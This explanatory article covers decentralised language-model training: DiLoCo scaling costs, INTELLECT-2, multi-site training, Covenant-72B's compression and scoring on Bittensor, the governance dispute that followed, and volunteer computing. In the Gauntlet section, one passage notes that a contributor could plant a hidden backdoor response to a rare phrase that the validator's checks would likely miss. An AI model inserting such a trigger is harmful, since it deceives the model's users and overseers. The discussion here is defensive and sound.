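When peers train separately, their models diverge, and averaging them loses some of the peers' work. More is lost as the number of peers grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this effect by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight peers, exchanging updates every 30 steps. They used the same total data for every model of a given size, so adding peers divided the work without increasing it.

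With two peers, DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training once models reached 2.4 billion parameters, and again in check runs at 4 and 10 billion. With eight peers it was always worse, although the gap in error narrowed from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters.

A gap of 1% sounds trivial, but reducing a model's error by 1% takes a lot of compute. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, with N for the number of parameters and M for the number of peers:

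error ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To cancel the effect of M peers, the parameter count N has to grow by a factor of M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or about M^0.118. The models in these experiments had 20 training tokens per parameter, so doubling a model's size also doubled its data and quadrupled its compute. Compute therefore has to grow by the square of the factor for N, or about M^0.24.

Epoch AI estimates from the same experiments that going from one peer to eight is like cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in peers cuts it by another factor of 1.5, the total loss at 10,000 peers is a factor of about 6. The formula gives a slightly larger loss.

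| Peers | Extra compute needed, from Epoch AI's 1.5 | Extra compute needed, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 3.0 times |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | 5.1 times |
| 10,000 | 6.0 times | 8.8 times |

Based on Epoch AI's figure, 10,000 peers would do as much useful work as about 1,700 equally powerful machines in one data centre. Each doubling of the number of peers would still raise the useful work by about 75%, but a decentralised project would need several times as much hardware as a company to do the same amount of work.

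The last three rows go far beyond the evidence, which stops at eight peers. They may overstate the penalty, because the formula applies the same one to models of every size. Converting the measured gaps in the same way gives an eight-peer penalty of about 2.2 for the smallest model and 1.3 for one of 2.4 billion parameters, so it may be smaller still for a frontier model. But returns fell off quickly in the one test that went well past eight peers. When Douillard and colleagues went from 8 peers to 64 in 2023, using eight times the compute and data, perplexity improved only from 15.08 to 14.95. That model was very small and may have had little left to gain.

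### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Prime Intellect trained its next model with reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication between peers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a maths problem with a known answer. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce ones like those that scored well. Writing the attempts is the slowest step, and the machines that do it don't need to contact one another. Each one downloads the current weights, writes its attempts and sends back the text.

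Reinforcement learning suits an internet connection because the workers' uploads are small. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and downloading them takes about 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second. A 10,000-token attempt is only about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a few thousandths of a second. *RL Post-Training on Macs*, from Pluralis, another company working on decentralised training, describes the network as a star, with a central trainer and the workers around it. The workers could be ordinary Macs. Because home connections stall without warning, the trainer can't wait for every worker, so some may write attempts with weights that are already out of date. According to Epoch AI, a lag of two to five updates is common.

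For INTELLECT-2, in 2025, more than 800 nodes wrote attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. The software discarded any group of attempts that had all scored the same, because the trainer could learn nothing from them, so each update required even more attempts. The nodes that wrote attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. Having nodes write attempts also created a new risk that a node could send back made-up text or secretly run a model that needed less compute. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes checks on untrusted nodes' computation, how they picked words, and whether their output was generally plausible.

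INTELLECT-2 is a better demonstration of the network than of the model. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason, so most of the finished model's ability probably came from Alibaba. Starting from a strong model also left limited room for improvement, and small gains are hard to distinguish from noise in the tests. The arrangement spread the labour more widely than control, because whoever runs the central trainer chooses the starting model, the problems and the rewards, and can ignore any node.

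INTELLECT-3 was larger again and also used reinforcement learning with out-of-date weights, but Prime Intellect trained it in a centralised setting, although the company's first large model had shown that training could work without a single cluster. Epoch AI expects INTELLECT-3's success to make larger decentralised runs possible, because the same software can be used for both kinds of training. It also suggests that a company with access to a cluster has little reason to train over the internet. A single cluster has fast connections and identical machines, and nobody has to check for cheating.

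### The same methods in large companies' hands

Large companies have their own reasons to train at several sites, mainly electricity. Li, Yu and Wu (2026), from Harvard and Meta, write that concentrating all the hardware for a training run in one building, or even one region, is increasingly impractical. Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that by November 2026 Google and the equipment makers Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link training sites. Microsoft is connecting data centres in different regions into a single system. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, the system will train models for both OpenAI and Microsoft.

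These companies may not need DiLoCo, because they can lay their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt design. It would put data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connect them in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as large as Grok 4's, in about 100 days.

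The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI imagines a model of 72 trillion parameters that takes a step roughly every five seconds, and allows a quarter of a second for each exchange. Light in fibre covers the 4,800 kilometres in 24 milliseconds. With links of 6 petabits per second, the numbers themselves take

72 × 10¹² parameters × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) ≈ 0.19 seconds

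so the exchange fits. Even if no training went on during the exchanges, they would add at most five days to the run.

One of these links would carry as much data as 100 million home connections at 60 megabits per second. Fibre and switches for the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the servers would cost about another $150 billion. A company that can afford the chips could therefore solve the bandwidth problem that shaped INTELLECT-1 at little extra cost. Epoch AI still expects companies to fill the largest single sites they can get before splitting a training run, because permits, repairs and software are all harder to manage across 23 sites.

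Companies already split the training of a single model across clusters. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Lockwood reports in *multicluster training* that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5. Nvidia trained a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site.

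In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) presented Decoupled DiLoCo, a new version of DiLoCo that divides a run into islands of hardware so that a failure in one doesn't stop the others. According to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, Google used it to train models of 12 billion parameters across four American regions, mixing two generations of chip. Average accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for the usual method. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, not much faster than the best links between INTELLECT-1's contributors. A volunteer project with good connections could plausibly use the same technique, but each of its islands would be a server or two, while Google's could be a whole data centre.

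## Training open to anyone: Covenant-72B and the Bittensor dispute

Prime Intellect approved everyone who supplied a server for INTELLECT-1. In March 2026 another company, Covenant AI, presented Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model it had trained over the internet without approving anyone. Anyone who met the technical requirements could join this permissionless run, earn cryptocurrency and leave.

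Strangers admitted to a training run of this size may have slow connections, and they may cheat. Covenant AI planned for uploads of 110 megabits per second, at which a peer would need almost an hour and a half to send even an 8-bit number for every parameter. A peer could also collect pay for a copy of somebody else's update, or send the same update under several names, and a saboteur might simply try to ruin the model. Covenant AI used a training method called SparseLoCo to cope with slow connections and a scoring system called Gauntlet to deal with untrusted work.

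### Sending one number in 64

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced SparseLoCo. It follows the same rounds as DiLoCo, but each peer sends only its largest changes and saves the rest for later. Peer r still starts by subtracting its new parameters from the shared ones:

Δᵣ = θ_old − θᵣ

It adds the changes that it left unsent in earlier rounds, which it stores in an error buffer eᵣ:

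aᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ

It then picks the k largest values, ignoring their signs, and rounds them. This is the message sᵣ that it sends:

sᵣ = Q(top-k(aᵣ))

Whatever the message leaves out, including the rounding errors, goes back into the buffer:

eᵣ_new = aᵣ − sᵣ

Finally, every peer averages the R messages and makes the same update, so all the copies match again:

θ_new = θ_old − α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) ÷ R

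Covenant AI set β to 0.95, so old leftovers slowly fade, and kept α at 1 for most of the run.

Small changes that continue in the same direction eventually grow large enough to send, because a peer stores what it doesn't send and adds 95% of it to the next round's change. Suppose a peer has four parameters, may send one value per round, and finds the same changes in two successive rounds: 0.08, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01. In the first round it sends 0.08 and stores the others. In the second round the first parameter is at 0.08 again, but the second has reached 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.0975, so the peer sends that instead.

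This buffer also serves as DiLoCo's outer momentum. In tests on a 512-million-parameter model, DiLoCo's final error was 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. Sarfi and colleagues found that each peer could keep its own momentum with no loss of quality, even if it deleted the largest entries after every round. An error buffer is very similar, since it drops the entries the peer has just sent, which are the largest. Simply adding top-k selection to ordinary DiLoCo worked badly. Choosing values at random gave an error of 2.98, much worse than the 2.70 from choosing the largest.

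SparseLoCo rounds values with the same scheme as INTELLECT-1 but divides the range into four intervals instead of 256, so each value takes 2 bits. In the tests, this did as well as full 32-bit precision, while using a single bit per value ruined the training.

Covenant AI divided the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest values from each. The receiver also has to know where in the block each value belongs, which takes 12 bits because 2¹² is 4,096. One block therefore needs

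64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a saving of 146 times. Most of the message consists of positions. A perfect code could bring these down to about 7.4 bits each, but the team found that getting close to this slowed the system too much. Peers exchanged updates every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent every number in full at every step.

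At this rate one update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes. Each peer also had to download the updates of up to 19 others, or about 38 gigabytes in total. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that peers trained for 20 minutes and then paused for an average of 70 seconds, using at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. That would put training at 94.5% of the time, compared with 83% for INTELLECT-1 across three continents. But downloading 38 gigabytes at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, much longer than the reported pause. The figures would roughly fit if each of a server's eight chips had its own allowance, in which case the peers needed connections of about 4 gigabits per second, far faster than most homes have.

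Compression also reduces model quality somewhat. The table shows the final error of the 512-million-parameter model when peers exchanged updates every 50 steps.

| Method | 8 peers | 16 peers | 32 peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo, best setting | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 1 value in 64 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

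At its best setting, SparseLoCo beats DiLoCo, but it does worse at Covenant AI's setting, which sends between an eighth and a quarter as many values. The performance loss was probably smaller in the real run, which exchanged updates more often and trained a much larger model. In a test with 2 billion parameters and 16 peers, SparseLoCo came within 0.02 of ordinary training while sending one value in 16. Nobody has measured the performance loss at 72 billion parameters, because training a second model in one data centre for comparison would cost too much.

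### Paying strangers for useful work

The payments came through Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes it as a marketplace that rewards people for contributing machine-learning models and for evaluating those of others. Bittensor has its own currency, TAO, and 128 "subnets", each devoted to one kind of work and with its own token. Covenant AI ran subnet 3, called Templar. On each subnet, participants called validators put up tokens as a stake and score everyone else's work, and the blockchain pays according to the scores.

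A validator could check a peer by repeating its training, but this would be expensive and would penalise peers who had found a better way to train. Gauntlet judges the result instead. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain, the validator takes a small step in the direction of a peer's update and measures the model's error before and after:

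loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − c × Δ, D)

Here L is the error on D, a random sample of text, Δ is the peer's update, and c keeps the step small. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. An update that raises the error gets a negative score.

These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a peer that does nothing differently, and the validator has time to test only a few peers each round. It therefore ranks those it has tested and updates a long-term rating for each, as chess ratings build up over separate games.

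To catch copying, the validator gives each peer its own portion of the training data and works out the loss score twice, on a sample of that portion and on other text. An update should help most with the text that the peer trained on. The validator keeps a running average m of the outcomes:

m_new = γ × m_old + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the assigned text improved more, −1 if it improved less)

A peer that passes nine tests out of ten averages about 0.8. A peer that copies another's update has no advantage on its own assigned text, so it passes about half the time and averages about zero. The final score is this average, m, multiplied by the peer's rating, so copying even an excellent update earns very little.

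The validator runs lighter checks on many more peers. It checks that each update arrives on time and in the right format, and uses a few sample parameters to tell whether the peer is working from the current version of the model. In the 2025 version, each failure multiplied m by 0.75, so five in a row cut it by about three quarters. That version also based pay on the square of the difference between a peer's score and the lowest score, to encourage people to combine their chips to produce one good update instead of registering many weak peers.

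In each round, the system averages the updates from the top-scoring peers with equal weight. It first rescales the updates relative to their median size, so that no peer can take over the model by sending very large updates.

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model, in what they believe was the first truly permissionless pre-training run. They acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a bad update can do damage before the validator downgrades the peer. A peer might also plant a hidden response to a rare phrase while improving the model on everything else. Gauntlet would probably miss this because it measures average error on ordinary text, and an open run allows unidentified people to try it.

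### A good model by the standards of 2023

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 72.7 × 10⁹ parameters × 1.1 × 10¹² tokens). This is eight times the compute used for INTELLECT-1, but a fourteenth of that used for the larger Apertus model and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At 21 minutes a round, the run's 6,190 rounds would have taken about three months.

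Lidin and colleagues compared the base model with four others. Consilience is a model the Psyche Foundation has been training over the internet with approved contributors. K2, from the LLM360 project, is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The scores are percentages from tests whose prompts included no worked examples, which probably explains why INTELLECT-1's scores differ from those in its own report.

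| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Where trained | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Open to anyone | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
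| School science (ARC-C) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Common-sense reasoning (WinoGrande) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scores far higher than the other models trained over the internet. Consilience scored no better than chance on general knowledge, though the tested version came from the first run of an unfinished project. Compared with the two models trained in data centres, Covenant-72B scores higher on general knowledge but lower on everyday situations and common sense. It used less training compute than either.

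Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in training data as well as training method. Covenant-72B took the lead on general knowledge only after a late change of data. Before the last 1.3% of its training, it scored 62.5 on that test, behind both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. Covenant AI then switched to a higher-quality mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics, and the score rose to 67.1. LLaMA-2-70B might have gained from a similar final stage. The results therefore show that strangers on the internet can train a competent large model, but not how much better the model would have been if trained on the same data in a single data centre.

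Covenant-72B matches LLaMA-2-70B, which came out three years earlier, in 2023, so it is well behind its contemporaries. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, scores 84.9 on general knowledge. During its main training, Covenant-72B could read only 2,048 tokens (about three pages) at a time, which rose to 8,192 after further training as a chatbot. The chatbot solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's chatbot. It could do simple writing and answer everyday questions, but it could not replace a frontier model for hacking, long programming tasks or research.

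### Twenty peers at a time

Covenant AI expected each peer to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, data-centre chips for training AI that are newer and more powerful than the H100. *The Bittensor Schism*, an article on TAO Daily, a news site for the Bittensor community, instead describes more than 70 contributors using "commodity GPUs and ordinary home internet connections". A SparseLoCo peer, like a DiLoCo peer, stores five numbers for each parameter, which takes about 1,450 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A server with eight B200s probably costs even more to rent than the ones INTELLECT-1's contributors supplied, so few people could afford to join, although no one needed permission.

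The figure of 70 is also a total for the whole three months, during which peers came and went and at least 70 different identification numbers contributed. Covenant AI capped each round at 20 contributors, and the average was 16.9. On average, 24.4 peers were submitting updates, so there was usually one available to replace a peer that dropped out.

Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower limit on the number of participants because an identification number can change owners. But one person can also hold several numbers, so there may have been fewer than 70 people. On average there were 17 servers with eight chips each, or about 135 chips, which a single company could easily have rented. The run is better evidence that a project can do without a list of approved contributors than that many people can take part.

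### Who could have stopped the run

Contributors could leave whenever they liked, but they had little say in the model they were training. Covenant AI chose and prepared the training text and set the learning rates. When fewer peers took part than planned, it lengthened the schedule. It also trained the chatbot version separately, after the open run had ended.

Peers uploaded every update to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and other peers downloaded it from there. Peers therefore didn't have to connect to one another directly, and the validator got reliable timestamps, but Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts. Peers could probably have moved to another provider, since the original system used a storage format that many companies support.

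A validator decided whose updates counted. Bittensor can combine the scores of several validators, but in the 2025 version of Gauntlet the validator with the most staked tokens had the most influence, because it supplied both the list of selected peers and the copy of the model that newcomers started from.

Whoever controls Bittensor's software can change the rules for everyone on the network. According to *Governance*, a page of Bittensor's documentation from mid-2026, the Opentensor Foundation authorised every upgrade using three keys, whose holders Bittensor calls the Triumvirate. Token holders had no on-chain vote.

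### Covenant AI leaves

On 9 April 2026, weeks after the model's release, Covenant AI founder Sam Dare announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare as calling the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate and changing the network whenever he liked. Steeves had helped write the 2025 paper on Gauntlet. His replies appear in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

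| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| He suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do this. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets because they weren't running, which affected payments as any sale would |
| He took away Covenant AI's right to moderate its own channels | He stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism for a time, then restored the ability |
| He withdrew support for its infrastructure on his own authority | He wasn't sure what this meant |
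| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the company | He sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and couldn't hide his sales |

The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible. Gaspar explains in *State of Bittensor*, a report from the crypto broker FalconX, that a subnet's share of new TAO depended at the time on how much TAO investors were moving into or out of it. A large holder could therefore reduce a subnet's income just by selling. But the formula averaged these flows over about 87 days, so a small sale should not have cut off payments suddenly.

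Steeves did not answer Dare's broader charge that he controlled the Triumvirate. Bittensor's documentation confirms that three foundation keys controlled upgrades, but not that Steeves told the other keyholders what to sign. When he stepped down as the foundation's chief executive, he had said "Not much will change" except his legal authority, according to TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* (Const is his online name). TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* reports that he also admitted the blockchain was not yet fully decentralised.

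TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Dare's announcement and later to about $262. Dare also sold Covenant AI's holdings in its three subnets for about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million. Gaspar writes that those subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40% almost immediately.

This sale drew most of the criticism. People who had invested in the subnets or supplied chips to them had no warning, and Dare was selling while his own announcement drove down the price. The owner of another subnet said Steeves had built the first version of Templar, given it to Dare for free and supported him financially. TAO Daily found that even some harsh critics of the exit thought the complaints about governance had merit. TAO Daily and Gaspar, who owns a website that tracks subnets, have an interest in Bittensor's reputation. Gaspar's statement that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations is too generous,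 since Steeves mostly just denied them.

Both sides' accounts imply that one person could seriously damage a network that claimed to have no centre. That person was Steeves if Dare is right, or Dare himself if his critics are right, since he controlled three subnets and could abandon them in an evening. Neither could withdraw the finished model, because Covenant AI had published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, but the group that might have trained a better version broke up.

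### What each side did next

Within days, Steeves had restarted subnet 3 as Teutonic. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, it began on 13 April with a 0.9-billion-parameter model, and the eventual goal is to train one with a trillion parameters. Dare still held the subnet's owner key at that point, and Steeves warned people not to buy its token.

Steeves said that he had written Templar's original mechanism and that it was too limited because it made everyone use the same hardware. Teutonic instead runs a contest in which anyone can submit a version of the current model. Validators test each version on 10,000 samples of text, and the one with the lowest error receives all of the subnet's payments until another version beats it. Contestants may use any chips and any training method.

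Steeves's contest removes the need to exchange updates during training, but it also removes most of the pooling of computing power, because each contestant has to train the whole model alone, starting from the last winner's version. Many people can do this with a billion-parameter model, but at a trillion parameters the likely winners would be organisations that already have large clusters.

Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its work outside Bittensor. In July its researchers published a revised version of the SparseLoCo paper. OpenAgents' *OAPN #3 — Templar Merge* says that some people who had worked on training at Templar moved to OpenAgents' network. Steeves claims that Dare is trying to use the Covenant-72B run to raise money.

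### Control for sale

Bittensor responded to the exit by making it possible to take a subnet away from its owner. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, describes the rules that took effect in July. People lock up a subnet's tokens in support of a candidate, who gains "conviction" as the locks age. For a permanent lock, t days old,

conviction = tokens locked × (1 − e^(−t ÷ 43))

so it counts for 63% of its full weight after 43 days and 86% after 86. Once a subnet is a year old and enough of its tokens are locked, ownership goes to the candidate with the most conviction.

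A later upgrade accidentally made takeovers cheaper. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) explains how the network corrected this in August by requiring one candidate to hold conviction worth more than 18% of a subnet's eligible tokens. The median cost of a takeover among the 88 subnets old enough to have one rose from 1,765 TAO to 3,915 TAO, or about $1.1 million at the price TAO fell to in the two hours after Dare's announcement. The existing owner was ahead on all 88. Owners also have an advantage because their own locks count in full immediately.

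These rules might help investors replace an owner who neglects a subnet, and they let everyone see when an owner unlocks tokens. They would not necessarily have stopped Dare, since an owner can still sell any tokens that aren't locked. They also give control to whoever can buy the most tokens, whereas wealth doesn't affect who is chosen in the lottery for a citizens' assembly. A Bittensor contributor who supplies chips but sells their tokens to pay for electricity has no influence.

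Bittensor also plans to limit the Triumvirate. Its *Governance Plan* would require two of the Triumvirate's three members to approve a proposal before it goes to up to 32 reviewers, half of them leading subnet owners and half large token holders. The reviewers could cancel the proposal if at least 51% voted against it. Otherwise it would take effect within two days, even if nobody voted. The Triumvirate could no longer push through a change that most reviewers opposed, but it could still block any proposal.

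TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that Steeves promised in May to deliver the new system that summer. When Bittensor updated the plan on 3 August, the system was not yet in use, and upgrades still needed only the Triumvirate's keys.

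## Volunteers' home computers: Folding@home and CrowdGPT

A contributor to Covenant-72B needed a server with eight data-centre chips. CrowdGPT is a much smaller project in which volunteers would train a language model on machines they already own. Scientists have used volunteers' computers for more than two decades. Volunteers contributed over a million devices to the largest such project, Folding@home, in 2020, but it simulates proteins, which is far easier to divide among computers than training a language model.

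### A million devices in three months

Folding@home began in 2000 to study how proteins fold. A volunteer's computer downloads a small piece of a simulation, called a work unit, runs it and sends back the result. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, report that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months, as people looked for a way to help against Covid-19. Their simulations revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins, which drugs might target.

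In April 2020 Folding@home announced a speed of about 2.4 exaFLOP per second, according to Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). This was more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations, and the peak is usually given more precisely as 2.43 exaFLOP per second.

Zimmerman and colleagues put the peak at only 1.01 exaFLOP per second. They counted devices active within a three-day window, while the project's website counted any device that had returned work in the past 50 days, according to *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020). They also assumed that every graphics card was slower than one released before 2015. Both figures, however, use a conversion that credits a graphics card with about twice the operations it performs, because an ordinary processor would need more steps to do the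 same work. Without the conversion, the 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores in the paper come to about 0.53 exaFLOP per second, almost 90% of it from the graphics cards.

Even 2.43 exaFLOP per second equals only about 2,400 H100 chips, counting each at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly its speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. This somewhat understates what the volunteers' computers could do for AI, since protein simulation needs more precise arithmetic than AI does and modern gaming cards are much faster at less precise arithmetic. But Anthropic was using the equivalent of more than a million H100s by the end of 2025.

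### Why proteins split and training doesn't

When Folding@home started, one computer could have taken thousands of years to simulate even a small protein folding. The researchers found they could replace one very long simulation with many short, independent ones that start from different shapes. They count how often the protein passes from each shape to each other shape, and use the counts to build a map called a Markov state model.

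As an invented example, suppose a protein has only two shapes, closed and open. Volunteers run 1,000 short simulations that start closed, and 10 of them end open. They run another 1,000 that start open, and 50 end closed. In the long run the protein must open as often as it closes, so if it is open for a share x of the time,

0.01 × (1 − x) = 0.05 × x

which makes x one sixth, or about 17%. No single computer had to watch the protein long enough to see this. If a volunteer switches off, the project loses one work unit, and a result that arrives three days late is still correct.

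The devices contact Folding@home's servers only at the beginning and end of a work unit, which takes from tens of minutes to a few days. At the 2020 peak, the servers received about 6 terabytes of data an hour, according to the project's director, Greg Bowman. Spread over a million devices, that is about 6 megabytes an hour each.

In training, each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so a thousand machines can't take the next thousand steps at once. They can share the work of a single step, or train alone for a while and then average their changes, as in DiLoCo. Either way, they have to keep merging their work, and a slow machine's update is based on a version of the model that the others have already changed.

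Part of the coronavirus research had the same problem. To capture the virus's spike protein opening, the researchers ran up to 22 rounds of 22 simulations, using each round to choose the starting points for the next. They ran this stage on Microsoft's commercial cloud, then gave the volunteers independent simulations.

### CrowdGPT's first 15 billion tokens

CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, the published description of the project's first model, gives a count of 657,787,392 parameters. It also mentions "approximately 502 million", but the layer sizes it lists produce exactly the larger number. In August 2026 the weights were still random, and the project planned to have volunteers download them and train them together. Training Transformers Together, a 2021 demonstration that has since finished, also invited the public to join a training run. Macrocosmos' *IOTA Overview* describes a current project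 that lets anyone take part and offers a "Train at Home" app.

When CrowdGPT drew a burst of attention in December 2026, it had eight contributors from three countries and had processed 15.64 billion tokens. If all of those tokens went into training Crowd-v1, the usual rule gives

6 × 6.58 × 10⁸ × 1.564 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

An H100 running at 30% of its peak low-precision speed could do this in about 29 hours, which would cost $58 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Training INTELLECT-1 took about a thousand times as much compute, and training Grok 4 took about eight million times as much.

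The number of tokens, about 24 per parameter, is reasonable for such a small model. It is slightly more than the 20 per parameter that Charles and colleagues used in their DiLoCo experiments. More volunteers could process more tokens, but they couldn't make the model much bigger if each has to hold a full copy.

The surge of interest also crashed CrowdGPT's server. Folding@home had a milder problem in 2020, when it couldn't create work units fast enough to keep every computer busy, so some of its 2.4 exaFLOP per second went unused, as Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* (2020) noted. A protein simulation can finish while the server is down, but separate copies of a language model diverge unless they are merged.

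CrowdGPT's contributors depend on the project's server and on its choice of model design and tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. The tokeniser's vocabulary matches that of Alibaba's Qwen3, and switching to a different vocabulary would mean starting again from random weights. The code is public and the licence lets anyone reuse the model, so unhappy volunteers could set up a rival server. They would need a recent copy of the weights and would have to persuade the other volunteers to move.

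### Could home PCs match Anthropic?

In June 2026 the technology commentator Brian Roemmele claimed that a quarter of America's home PCs would together match Anthropic. He put their combined speed at 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOP per second. A million H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach 1,000 exaFLOP per second, 400 to 800 times as much.

His estimate of the hardware is actually too low. If Americans have about 120 million home PCs, a quarter is 30 million, and his figures allow each one 0.04 to 0.08 trillion operations per second. By Zimmerman and colleagues' figures, that is about what one or two cores of a desktop processor from 2013 can do. A fairer calculation uses

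useful speed = machines × speed of each × share of the day online ÷ loss from training separately

Suppose one home PC in five has a gaming card that does 40 trillion low-precision operations per second and the rest do 2.5 trillion, for an average of 10 trillion. Suppose also that each machine is available for eight hours a day, and that training separately wastes five sixths of the work, as Epoch AI's figures imply for 10,000 peers.

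| Who takes part | Machines | Average speed (trillion per second) | Combined peak (exaFLOP per second) | Useful speed (exaFLOP per second) | A million H100s are faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of US home PCs | 30 million | 10 | 300 | 17 | 60 times |
| The same number, all gaming PCs | 30 million | 40 | 1,200 | 67 | 15 times |
| As many as joined Folding@home, all gaming PCs | 1 million | 40 | 40 | 2.2 | 450 times |

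The speeds, hours and number of PCs are rough assumptions, but no plausible change to them would make the claim true. The loss factor of 6 is probably too low, because millions of machines would waste a larger share of their work than 10,000 would. If the same rule held for the ten million machines online at any moment in the first row, the factor would be 23 and the H100s would be 230 times faster. The last row uses the most realistic turnout, which assumes a worldwide emergency.

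Memory is an even harder limit. A DiLoCo peer needs 20 bytes per parameter, so a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, which is a lot for a home computer, can hold a model of about 1.2 billion parameters. Moving some of the data to the computer's ordinary memory might double that. Thirty million such PCs could train a small model on a huge amount of text, but they could not train a model the size of INTELLECT-1 if each had to keep a full copy.

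Upload speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. With Covenant AI's compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model would take about an hour to send at 60 megabits per second, so each machine would have to work alone for several hours between exchanges. Downloads would be a bigger obstacle, because each of Covenant AI's peers fetched updates from up to 19 others, and no computer could fetch them from a million. Servers would have to add the updates together first, and whoever ran those servers could stop the training.

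### Splitting the model between machines

A home computer can help train a larger model if it holds only part of that model. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers across a chain of machines. Groups that pool their computers to run a model split it the same way, but in training, corrections also travel back along the chain. When running a model, each token has to pass through the whole chain before the next can start. In training, the whole text already exists, so thousands of tokens can move down the chain together and the delay matters much less.

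SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on what they called the square-cube law. The message between two machines grows in proportion to the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it, while the work in a layer grows with the square of the width:

training work per token in one layer ≈ 6 × 12 × width²

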